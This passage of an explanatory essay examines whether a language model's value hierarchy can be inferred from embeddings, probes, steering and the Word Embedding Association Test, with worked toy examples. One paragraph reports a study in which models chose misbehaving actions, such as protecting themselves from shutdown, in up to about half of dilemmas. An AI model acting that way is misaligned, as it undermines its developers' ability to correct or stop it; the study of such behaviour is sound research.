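# Inferring a language model's value hierarchy from the words it associates with moral concepts

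## What a value hierarchy is and what an embedding can show of it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. It represents every word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. To try to infer what a model values, researchers take a moral word such as "justice" and look at which words or ideas the model represents similarly, or which ones the model produces when prompted for free associations. They treat the results as evidence about the model's moral outlook, and some also derive a value hierarchy, an ordering of the model's values.

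Suppose the words closest to "justice" in some model are "fairness", "law" and "punishment". This list is consistent with several readings. The model may treat fairness as a part of justice, favour punishment, or put the law before mercy when the two conflict. Or its training text may contain many reports of criminal trials, in which case we can infer little about its values from the list.

A contributor to an online discussion forum wrote that a model's token embedding matrix, the table that holds one list of numbers for each word or word fragment, is in a sense a "machine ontology". It fixes what belongs with what before the model processes any input, and different models may have learned different tables. The contributor worried that a model that associates AI with evil may start out in the role of a villain when told that it is an AI. They suggested measuring the closeness of many pairs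 of words and then testing how the models behave.

The essay *Vector Theory* (2026) goes further and treats a word's position as its entire meaning. On that view, the meaning of "justice" for a language model is its place relative to "fairness", "law", "equality" and "revenge", so moving any of those words also changes what "justice" means. Even if that is right about meaning, it doesn't settle what the model values. How much an embedding can show about that depends largely on what information its numbers contain.

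### Embeddings, activations and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a text. Each word has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. Training adjusts these numbers as the network learns to predict the next word, and words that fit the same contexts end up with similar vectors. For example, "dog" or "cat" could complete "I hired a pet sitter to feed my ...", but "chair" is unlikely to, so the vector for "dog" ends up closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair".

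Fitting the same gaps differs from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in text. "Justice" and "court" often co-occur, though one can rarely replace the other. (Raw counts favour common words, so researchers often prefer pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words co-occur to how often they would by chance.) Neither fitting the same gaps nor co-occurrence indicates approval. "She had always thought of him as ..." can end in "good" or "evil", and opposites that share contexts in this way can lie close together.

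The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector a. Take a toy model with two numbers per word, in which "justice" is (3, 4), "fairness" is (4, 3) and "custard" is (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. For "justice" and "fairness", the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For "justice" and "custard", the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the two words are unrelated in this model. The nearest neighbours of a word are the words with the highest similarity to it.

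The cosine between "justice" and "fairness" is the same whichever word comes first, so it cannot by itself show that one falls under the other or outranks it. Any hierarchy has to come from something added to the cosine, such as a clustering procedure or a chosen reference point.

The embedding table is also only the input stage of the model. According to *LLM Basics*, an online tutorial, the program splits the input into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each token, and passes the vectors to the rest of the network. The lookup gives "justice" the same vector in "justice for the victims" as in "a justice of the peace". Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words. The numbers these layers compute while the model reads a particular text are its activations. The table's vectors are the same for every text, so any information the model has about a particular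 situation has to be in the activations.

*Mapping the semantic void*, another exploration from an online forum, gives a further reason for caution about treating the table as an ontology. It prompted GPT models to define points in embedding space that correspond to no token. The definitions fell into layers by distance from the centre, and a few odd topics recurred at some distances, including holes and small flat yellowish-white things. The write-up calls this "a crude, and rather bizarre, ontology" but does not explain it, and it would be rash to take the result for a world view.

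### Directions, probes and steering

Instead of asking what lies near a word, researchers can look for a direction, or axis: a line in embedding or activation space along which one attribute increases. A common recipe is the difference of means. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, ran 48 sentences about morally good acts through several models, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city at the risk of being shot, and 48 sentences about morally bad ones. At each layer they averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

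d = mean(good) − mean(bad)

Cho and colleagues scored a new sentence by projecting its activations onto d, which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in d and adding the products. In two dimensions, if the good sentences average (5, 2) and the bad ones (1, 2), then d is the difference, (4, 0). The second number doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there. A new sentence at (3, 9) scores 12 and one at (2, 1) scores 8, so the first ranks as better. If the good sentences were also longer or more formal than the bad ones, d would include that difference too. Cho and colleagues therefore tested d on 464 other scenarios that people had already rated, and found that its scores correlated with the human ratings.

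A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given distinction, such as good versus bad. It learns a weight for each number in the activations, adds up the weighted numbers, and labels the sentence "good" or "bad" depending on whether the total passes a threshold. If it labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain the distinction in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

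Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds the direction while the model is running and checks whether its answers change. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, did this with a "good news" direction in open-source models and found that neutral prompts shifted towards positive ones. Ablation removes a direction instead. Cho and colleagues found that plain removal gave unreliable results in their checks, so they subtracted twice as much, which flips the activations to the opposite side of the axis. If the answers change as expected, the direction has some causal effect on them, but the test doesn't establish what the direction represents. A direction built from good and bad news may represent cheerfulness as much as value.

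### Three orders that go by the name of hierarchy

People use "value hierarchy" to mean at least three things. A taxonomic order places some concepts under others; for example, it may place fairness under justice. An evaluative order places things on a scale from bad to good. A priority order determines which value prevails when two conflict.

The three orders can differ even for a small set of values. Suppose a judge's taxonomy treats fairness as a part of justice and places mercy under kindness, so it doesn't compare mercy with the other two. On her evaluative scale, mercy is the most admirable, followed by justice and then fairness, which she considers the least a court can offer. But she gives fairness priority over mercy, always refusing when a sympathetic defendant asks for a lighter sentence than others got for the same offence. A researcher who recovered one of these orders perfectly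 would still get the others wrong.

When psychologists speak of a person's values, they usually mean priorities. Shalom Schwartz's theory holds that people's values form an ordered system of priorities, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what they do (Schwartz, 2022). By contrast, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "hierarchical relationships" to mean how strongly specific values belong to a handful of broad factors, which is closer to a taxonomy.

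A model's choices between pairs of wrongs may also fail to give a priority order, because choices yield a ranking only if they are transitive. Transitivity means that if the model judges x at least as wrong as y, and y at least as wrong as z, it also judges x at least as wrong as z. If a model judges cruelty worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than desecration, and desecration worse than cruelty, no list from worst to least bad can represent its choices.

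Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether the moral judgments of five models fit a single ranking. They presented pairs of short stories, each story violating a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. Each model went through 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity with the stories in two orders. Under a lenient criterion, which required only that the more probable answer in every pair fit a single ranking, 36 of the 60 sets passed. Only 8 passed when the model had to give those answers a probability of at least 0.9. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or changed how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, with xAI's Grok, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

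Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models produced tidy, very similar rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities off the first token of each answer, with any reasoning stage switched off, so models that deliberate before answering might do better. Still, the result matters for every method that relies on directions. Projecting values onto an axis gives each one a number, and numbers can always be ranked, so the method will return an order even if the model's choices don't follow one.

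### Represented and held values

A represented value is one that a person or model has information about, while a held value is one that guides what they do. Someone who grew up in a strict religious community and left it may still know exactly what counts there as modest dress, and reliably predict which skirt will cause a scandal. She no longer lives by the code, so she represents it without holding it. Ye and colleagues define values as broad beliefs or principles that guide behaviour, cognition and decisions. Under such a definition, a value that a model merely represents is not one of the model's own values.

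A language model has to represent many values just to predict text. Continuing a sermon, a gangster's monologue and a party manifesto requires information about three different outlooks. So a successful probe for loyalty, for example, is weak evidence that loyalty guides the model.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence a model's behaviour, but advised against reading them as proof that the model feels anything. Similarly, a representation of fairness might affect some of a model's answers without amounting to a stable commitment to fairness. How far we could say the model holds fairness as a value would depend on how often fairness prevails, and over what.

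*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this distinction for language models. It argues that the process that shapes a model's responses never separates knowledge from values, because an answer has to be both factually correct and normatively good to survive, and a model that learns to imitate human argument picks up the values implicit in it. For example, it claims that a model asked how to make more paperclips will never propose human flesh as a raw material. The argument is partly right, since an assistant's idea of decent conduct and its tendency to produce decent answers come from the same training. But human text also contains the arguments of swindlers, and a model can learn to reproduce those. We still have to observe a model's behavior to find out which of the outlooks it has learned will govern its conduct, and when.

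Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour and found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24). Asking about capable AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself. The answers therefore look like common knowledge about AI assistants, which is a represented value.

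*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) ran a test related to the worry about AI and evil. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, then posed dilemmas in which an AI assistant could either act as its developers would want or misbehave, for example by protecting itself from shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text picked the bad action 45% of the time. The figure was 31% when most discussion of AI was removed from the training text, and 9% when documents about well-behaved AI systems were added. So what the training text says about AI can affect behaviour. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the figure only from 45% to 51%, however, and the rise did not carry over to a second set of questions. After all the models had gone through the same later training as assistants, the model trained on those added documents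 chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Counting links between AI and evil in the training text would have ranked those two models in the wrong order. The study did not measure embeddings, so the forum contributor's exact question remains open.

### Thin and thick words

Moral words differ in how much they describe. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Max good evaluates him but hardly describes him, while calling Jane courageous evaluates her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Philosophers call words like "good" and "wrong" thin, and words like "courageous", "cruel" and "honest" thick.

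The descriptive half of a thick word seriously complicates inferring values from an embedding. "Cruel" may lie near "pain" simply because cruelty involves pain, regardless of the word's evaluative meaning. People can also accept a thick word's description but reject its evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that many people understand "chaste" and "lewd" but object to the sexual morality that the words normally convey.

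Philosophers disagree about whether a researcher could, even in principle, separate a word's evaluation from its description. John McDowell argued that the two are inseparable. If "lewd" were a neutral description plus a condemnation, an outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought this impossible without some grasp of its users' point of view. Critics reply that the two parts may be distinct even if the neutral part isn't enough to apply the word. On their view, "selfish" could mean bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first, without the word's meaning including the details that make it bad. If McDowell is right, a model that uses "lewd" correctly in new cases must represent something evaluative, but it need not hold the value, since it could grasp the point of view without sharing it.

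Thin words such as "good" carry little descriptive content, but they apply to meals and sentences as well as deeds. Cho and colleagues tested whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. Human raters kept grammar and morality separate, and their scores for the two on the same sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. The closed models in the study did not confuse morality with grammar, although some let morality affect their estimates of what an object was worth. An axis for "good" in a model like Qwen2.5 7B may therefore measure more than moral goodness, or moral goodness may influence judgements that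 should not depend on it.

### Two maps of human values

Most of the research borrows its list of values from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory explains human morality through five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added as a sixth. Each runs from a vice to a virtue, and psychologists have compiled dictionaries that assign English words to the two ends, which makes the theory useful for work on word embeddings. The list is not settled, and *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers now divide fairness into equality and proportionality. Under the theory, individuals set their own priorities among the concerns, but the theory does suggest which concerns should group together, and researchers can look for that grouping inside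 a model.

Schwartz's theory covers more than morality, with ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, so that neighbours are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite concern for others. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* describes this structure as apparently universal across cultures. The circle doesn't rank the values, so two people can share it and still differ over whether power or benevolence comes first. To find a person's priorities, psychologists use instruments such as the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble the fictional people described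 (*Teaching Values to Machines*, 2026).

### Why researchers turn to associations

Many researchers have given models the questionnaire directly. *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found the answers vary with the order and labelling of the options, even though neither should matter. The answers also shift towards what is socially desirable when the model can infer that someone is assessing it.

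*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows how large the problem can be. Libovický put questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and measured how far their answers were from those of people in several countries. The distance between countries ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). Mistral 7B was 0.022 from Americans when it explained itself before answering and Libovický sampled many answers. With the same model and questions, the distance was 0.188 when he took only the most likely continuation at each step, far more than between any two of the countries. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found less instability, reporting that rewording affected self-reports only moderately and hardly affected tasks in which models had to choose an action.

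The questionnaires may also be in the training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, asked 21 models what each item of four well-known questionnaires measures, among them the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models scored 0.94 on average, where 1 is perfect. The stronger ones could also hit a target score on request, missing by 0.1 to 0.2 points per item. Some of this may not be memory. A reader who has never seen a questionnaire can often guess what an item measures, and the models' attempts to reconstruct the items were on average no closer to the originals than a plain definition of the trait would be. Either way, a model's score reveals little about its values if the model can tell what each question measures and can produce any score on request.

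Word associations may avoid this problem. In a word association test, the participant gets a cue such as "volunteer" and gives the first words that come to mind, perhaps "help" or "kind". Xiang and colleagues chose this method for language models because the task doesn't mention morality or have an approved answer to aim for, and because earlier work had shown that people's moral judgements can be recovered from their associations. Reading embeddings and activations takes this further, because the researcher does so without asking the model about values. But the associations come from the training text, just as the leaked questionnaires do, and a model can link "volunteer" with "kind" because people write that way, whether or not kindness affects its behaviour.

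## Lists of nearest words and the embedding association test

The simplest way to look for a model's values in its embeddings is to list the nearest neighbours of a moral word, which takes a few lines of code. Words can appear on this list for several reasons, most of which have little to do with values, even though the list looks like a summary of the moral word's meaning in the model.

### What gets onto the list

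*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Two of these, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", have the opposite meaning. The three nearest neighbours of "east" were "west", "north" and "south".

A list for "justice" can mix even more kinds of word. "Fairness" may appear as a near-synonym and "injustice" as an opposite. "Criminal" may appear because "criminal justice" is a fixed phrase, and "prosecutor" because it belongs to the same topic. "Mercy" may appear because it is also a virtue. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, notes that members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog", can look as similar as true synonyms.

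A word can be on the list because it co-occurs with the moral term or because it appears in similar contexts. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) calls these first-order and second-order similarity, and gives "Toronto" and "Melbourne" as an example of the second. On the list for "justice", "criminal" would appear mainly because of co-occurrence and "mercy" mainly because of shared contexts. Cosine similarity is a single number, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

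Some entries in these lists carry no meaning. McCormick (2025) compares a model's internal vectors with its vocabulary and finds that the closest matches are often extremely common tokens, such as "the", or extremely rare ones, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick filters out both, along with fragments of words. This is sensible, but it means a published list of neighbours may look tidier than the raw output.

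### Pointwise mutual information, with an example

PMI measures the first route. For two words x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x) is the share of text windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words.

Suppose a researcher cuts a body of text into 1,000,000 short windows. "Justice" occurs in 1,000 of them, "criminal" in 2,000, and both in 200. If the words were independent, they would share about 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 windows. The actual count is 100 times as high, so their PMI is log₂ 100 = 6.64. "Fairness" occurs in 500 windows, 25 of them with "justice", where chance would give 0.5. That ratio is 50, so the PMI is log₂ 50 = 5.64. "Criminal" therefore ranks above "fairness" in the list of words associated with "justice", because "criminal justice" is a common phrase, even though "fairness" is the word that names a value.

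If a newspaper doubled its coverage of the criminal justice system, these numbers would change without any change in people's values. Rare words can also score too high. A misspelt surname that occurs in only two windows, one of which happens to contain "justice", has a ratio of 500 and a PMI of 8.97, higher than both "criminal" and "fairness".

Many word embeddings have these properties because they compress the same counts. Skip-gram is a common way to train the word vectors known as word2vec. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite Levy and Goldberg's proof that skip-gram in effect compresses a large table of PMI values, all lowered by the same constant, into short vectors. GloVe does something similar with the logarithms of raw co-occurrence counts. Language models learn their token tables by predicting text, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but they learn from the same kind of text.

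### Why "injustice" sits beside "justice"

Opposites appear together in text more often than synonyms do. In *Computing Lexical Contrast*, Mohammad and colleagues (2013) collected 1,358 pairs of contrasting words, such as "agitation" and "calmness". They matched each with a synonym pair ("agitation" and "ferment") and with a random pair whose second word was about as common as the opposite. They counted how often the words in each pair occurred within a five-word window in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The average PMI was 1.471 for the contrasting pairs, 0.412 for the synonyms and 0.032 for the random pairs. One explanation is that writers put opposites side by side for effect, in constructions such as "from X to Y" and "either X or Y".

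The contrasting words also shared more contexts than the synonyms did, scoring 0.064 against 0.056 on a standard measure, with 0.036 for random pairs. So both measures associate "justice" with "injustice". But individual pairs varied too much for either measure to reliably distinguish opposites from synonyms. For the average word in the study, 3,559 other words had a higher PMI with it than its opposite did, and many of these were only related to it by topic.

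Words with opposite meanings can be close neighbours because they share a subject and differ only in polarity. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes "hot" and "cold" as sharing a domain, temperature, while lying at opposite ends of a polarity axis. In a toy model where the first number stands for the domain of law and the second for polarity, "justice" could be at (3, 1) and "injustice" at (3, −1). Their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so they are close neighbours despite having opposite polarity, the only one of the two numbers that matters for a study of values. Similarly, the Macquarie Thesaurus puts honesty in category 369 and dishonesty in category 370 because they are related in subject, which doesn't imply approval of dishonesty.

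However, opposites are not fully interchangeable. Mohammad and colleagues cite an experiment by Charles and Miller in which people saw sentences with an adjective missing, and most did not confuse the missing word with its opposite. The rest of the sentence evidently gives clues, which a model that predicts text well should learn to use.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that language models encode the difference between synonyms and opposites, but that cosine similarity mostly fails to capture it. They ran word pairs from WordNet, a large database of relations between English words, through Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models of increasing size. By cosine similarity, synonyms and opposites were almost indistinguishable at most of the layers they checked. They then trained linear probes to sort pairs into synonyms, opposites,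 two hierarchical relations and unrelated words. At its best layer, the Llama probe correctly identified 98% of the opposites. The comparison is a little uneven because the probes used words in short neutral sentences, while the cosine test used bare words. The results suggest that the model's activations distinguish "justice" from "injustice" well enough, but that a list of nearest words loses this distinction.

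The same probes also provide evidence about taxonomic order, meaning which of two words names the broader category. A single cosine cannot show this order, although patterns of co-occurrence across many words can still yield a tree of concepts. Diera and Scherp swapped the words in their hierarchical pairs and checked whether the probes reversed their answers. In Llama, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for one direction and 24 for the other. The activations carry some information about direction, though unevenly.

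Another remedy is to adjust the vectors. Counter-fitting, the method of Mrkšić and colleagues, pushes known opposites apart and pulls known synonyms together, while keeping each word near its old neighbours as far as possible. Afterwards, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" no longer appeared in the list for "expensive". For GloVe, agreement with human ratings of similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. But the method needed 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing databases. Such input is fine for a restaurant search engine, for which Mrkšić and colleagues even entered "Chinese" and "Indian" as opposites. The method is much less useful for finding out what a model values, because the researcher would have to specify beforehand whether justice and mercy are opposed, which is what the researcher wants to learn.

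### The Word Embedding Association Test

A list of neighbours also lacks a reference point, so it can't show whether a word is more closely associated with good or with bad. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) supplied one with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which became the most common association test for word vectors. WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

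The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The test statistic adds up the scores in X and subtracts the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size puts the difference on a standard scale:

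d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all target words

Suppose "rose" scores 0.3, "tulip" 0.1, "wasp" −0.1 and "flea" −0.3. The statistic is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The flowers' mean is 0.2, the insects' mean is −0.2, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.224, so d = 0.4/0.224 = 1.79, out of a maximum of 2.

For the permutation test, the researcher pools the target words and divides them into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the original division. Four words allow six divisions, and none gives a statistic above 0.8, so p is 0, but four words are too few to support much of a conclusion. Caliskan and colleagues used the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects, which allow about 126 trillion divisions.

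"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size 1.50), and musical instruments were closer to them than weapons were (1.53). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer to career words than female names were (1.81). The vectors reproduced every human association tested.

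Caliskan and colleagues warn that these numbers mean something different in psychology, where the subjects are people rather than words. Here, a tiny p-value means that a random regrouping of the words would rarely produce so large a difference. It doesn't measure how many people share the attitude or whether a program acts on it. Some of the associations reflect facts about the world. In a related test on 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. A model could use this association to guess that a nurse is a woman without holding any view about who should become a nurse.

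A version of WEAT for values might compare words for loyalty with words for fairness and see which lie closer to "good". This would give at most an evaluative order, not a priority order. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of attribute words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, prints the lists in full. The pleasant words include "honest", "loyal" and "freedom", but also "diamond", "diploma" and "vacation". The unpleasant words include "murder" and "abuse", but also "divorce", "poverty" and "vomit". Closeness to these words measures pleasantness, so an honourable but grim duty would probably score low. Honesty's score would be inflated, because "honest" is on the pleasant list and has a cosine of 1 with itself.

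### How word frequency can imitate bias

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that WEAT can show an association that the text doesn't contain. They call a word unbiased between two attribute words if its entries for both are equal in the table of co-occurrence statistics that the embedding compresses. If the compression loses nothing and the geometry meets some conditions, the word's vector has the same dot product with both attribute words. But WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, and a vector's squared length is roughly linear in the logarithm of its word's frequency. So if one attribute word is more common than the other, the two cosines differ even though the dot products are equal.

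For example, let the vector for "pleasant" have length 4 and the one for "unpleasant" length 5. "Door" and "curtain" both have length 3. "Door" has a dot product of 6 with each attribute word, and "curtain" has 3 with each, so both are unbiased. The cosines for "door" are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/15 = 0.4, so its score is 0.1. The cosines for "curtain" are 3/12 = 0.25 and 3/15 = 0.2, so its score is 0.05. By WEAT, then, "door" is more pleasant than "curtain".

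With only one target word on each side, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap between the two scores, because the standard deviation is half that gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" using "womanly" and "manly", and got the maximum effect from a difference of 0.001. They also reversed a result by changing the attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they used "woman" and "man". Larger sets of words make such flukes less likely, but testing "justice" against "loyalty" as single words will always give a maximal effect.

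The frequency problem matters more for moral words than for gender words. "Man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl", are about equally common in most texts, but "good" is far more common than "evil" and has many uses besides moral praise.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement that avoids the cosine. It takes the difference between two attribute vectors, scales it to length 1, and projects the target word onto it without dividing by the target's own length. For a single pair of attribute words in skip-gram vectors, the result is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, the target word's probability near one attribute word divided by its probability near the other. The measure therefore still reflects co-occurrence, which let them compare the association in the embedding with the one in the Wikipedia text. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was nearly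 the same in the text and the embedding (0.119 and 0.125). For 68 gender-stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. They attribute the rise to second-order similarity, which pulls words together when they share contexts. If moral words behave similarly, an embedding may exaggerate a moderate link in the text between, say, "justice" and "punishment".

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed that frequency can mislead a real study. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. After training a base set of word vectors on tweets from all the areas, they continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each one. WEAT then gave every area a score for how much closer its pleasant words were to typically white names than to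 typically Black names. The scores correlated with white residents' and others' bias on the Implicit Association Test (0.23) and with self-reported bias (0.23). Both correlations survived controls for poverty, education, population and region.

The coefficients fell to 0.06 and 0.10, and neither was statistically significant, after a control was added for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to white ones. Word vectors tend to group rare words together, and negative words are on average rarer than positive ones. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so their vectors move closer to those of unpleasant words. Even before this control was added, areas whose white residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys had lower anti-Black scores (−0.19), which was a warning sign. The result for residential segregation is a little less clear, because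 adding the control for names left the coefficient at −0.12, although it was no longer statistically significant.

Word frequency could easily distort a test of values too. "Temperance" is a much rarer word than "freedom", so the test might place it closer to the unpleasant words just because it is rarer. A ranking of values by their closeness to "good" could then largely reflect how often people mention each one.

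### Raw distances in GPT-J

The WEAT studies used kinds of word vectors that predate today's language models. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Matthew Watkins measured the token embeddings of the language model GPT-J, which represents each of its 50,257 tokens as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Nearly all the vectors had a length of about 2 and were about 1 away from their average. Watkins also sampled 10 million pairs of tokens and found that the distances between them fell in a surprisingly narrow range.

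The average vector lay 1.718 from the origin. The mean dot product of two random tokens is the square of this distance, or 2.95, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 2 × 2, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.74. In a table like this one, the baseline for unrelated words is therefore about 0.74 rather than 0, and a similarity of 0.75 between "justice" and "fairness" would be no more than one expects from any two tokens.

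Watkins first thought that training had produced the narrow bands. Dmitry Vaintrob, a commenter on *Mapping the semantic void*, replied that random vectors with many entries behave in much the same way. The squared length of such a vector is a sum of thousands of independent terms, and the large and small terms nearly balance out, so the vectors have almost equal lengths and lie at almost equal distances from any fixed point. Another commenter, leogao, demonstrated this by generating 10,000 random vectors of 1,000 numbers each, all shifted away from the origin, which showed the same two bands even though they didn't represent words. Watkins accepted the point. Vaintrob still found the tokens' large average surprising, since random vectors centred on the origin would nearly cancel out when averaged, and suggested that the tokens might share a direction that means something like "a concept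 exists here".

Raw distance from the average also turned out to be a poor guide to meaning, and direction matters much more. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved the vector for "broccoli" straight towards and away from the average, asking GPT-J for a definition at each step. GPT-J described a vegetable or plant at distances from 0.54 to about 145, but a member of the British Royal Family at 0.512. *Mapping the semantic void III* instead moved vectors in random directions while keeping their distance from the average fixed. Almost no trace of the original definition remained once a vector had moved more than 1 unit. Distance probably matters less because GPT-J rescales vectors to a standard length before using them, as Joseph Miller, another commenter, suggested.

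The experiments also show that a default answer can easily be mistaken for a finding about the model. One of the most common definitions of random points was "a person who is a member of a group". Watkins later got the same definition by asking about an empty string, with no special vector involved, so it may not show that belonging is central to GPT-J's outlook. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiments to fifteen other open models and found many of the same odd outputs, again without an explanation.

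### Corrections and their limits

Researchers can choose attribute words that are about equally common, or they can control for frequency statistically, as van Loon and colleagues recommend. They can also use word vectors from methods that try to remove frequency information. Matching is hard for moral words because requiring equally common words may exclude "good" itself. Statistical control works only for variables that researchers have thought of, and the standard controls in the Twitter study missed the important one despite being fairly extensive.

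Centring means subtracting the average vector from every word before computing cosines. In GPT-J this lowers the expected similarity of two random tokens from 0.74 to about 0, which makes zero a sensible baseline again. Centring does not separate opposites such as "justice" and "injustice", because they share a legal domain that most of the vocabulary lacks, and subtracting the average of all words leaves most of that overlap in place. It may also discard some meaning. DaemonicSigil, a commenter on Watkins's work, argued that the average leans towards areas where a language has many words with similar meanings, such as snow in a language with a hundred words for it. If so, the average reflects what people talk about, and subtracting it changes the results.

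A random baseline helps avoid reading too much into a single similarity score. Suppose that, after centring, "fairness" has a similarity of 0.32 to "justice", while a thousand random words of the same frequency average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03. "Fairness" is then ten standard deviations above the random average, too far to be an accident of geometry. But a score above the baseline doesn't show that two words have similar meanings. When Mohammad and colleagues compared word pairs with frequency-matched random pairs, opposites scored even further above the random pairs than synonyms did. "Criminal" would also score above the baseline for "justice", because people often write "criminal justice".

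## Concept trees that arise from word co-occurrence

Co-occurrences among many words can show that one concept falls under another, but a single cosine, such as the one between "justice" and "fairness", cannot. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies "is-a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. Words that are close together in such a taxonomy also tend to appear close together in text, and the paper argues that this alone is enough to put the taxonomy into the embeddings. If so, the taxonomic order in a model's tree of moral concepts may come only from word co-occurrence.

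### From co-occurrence to a tree

Nava and Wyart take their taxonomy from WordNet and measure the distance between two words by the number of steps along the tree, so "owl" is two steps from "animal". They measure co-occurrence with a matrix that has a row and a column for every word:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

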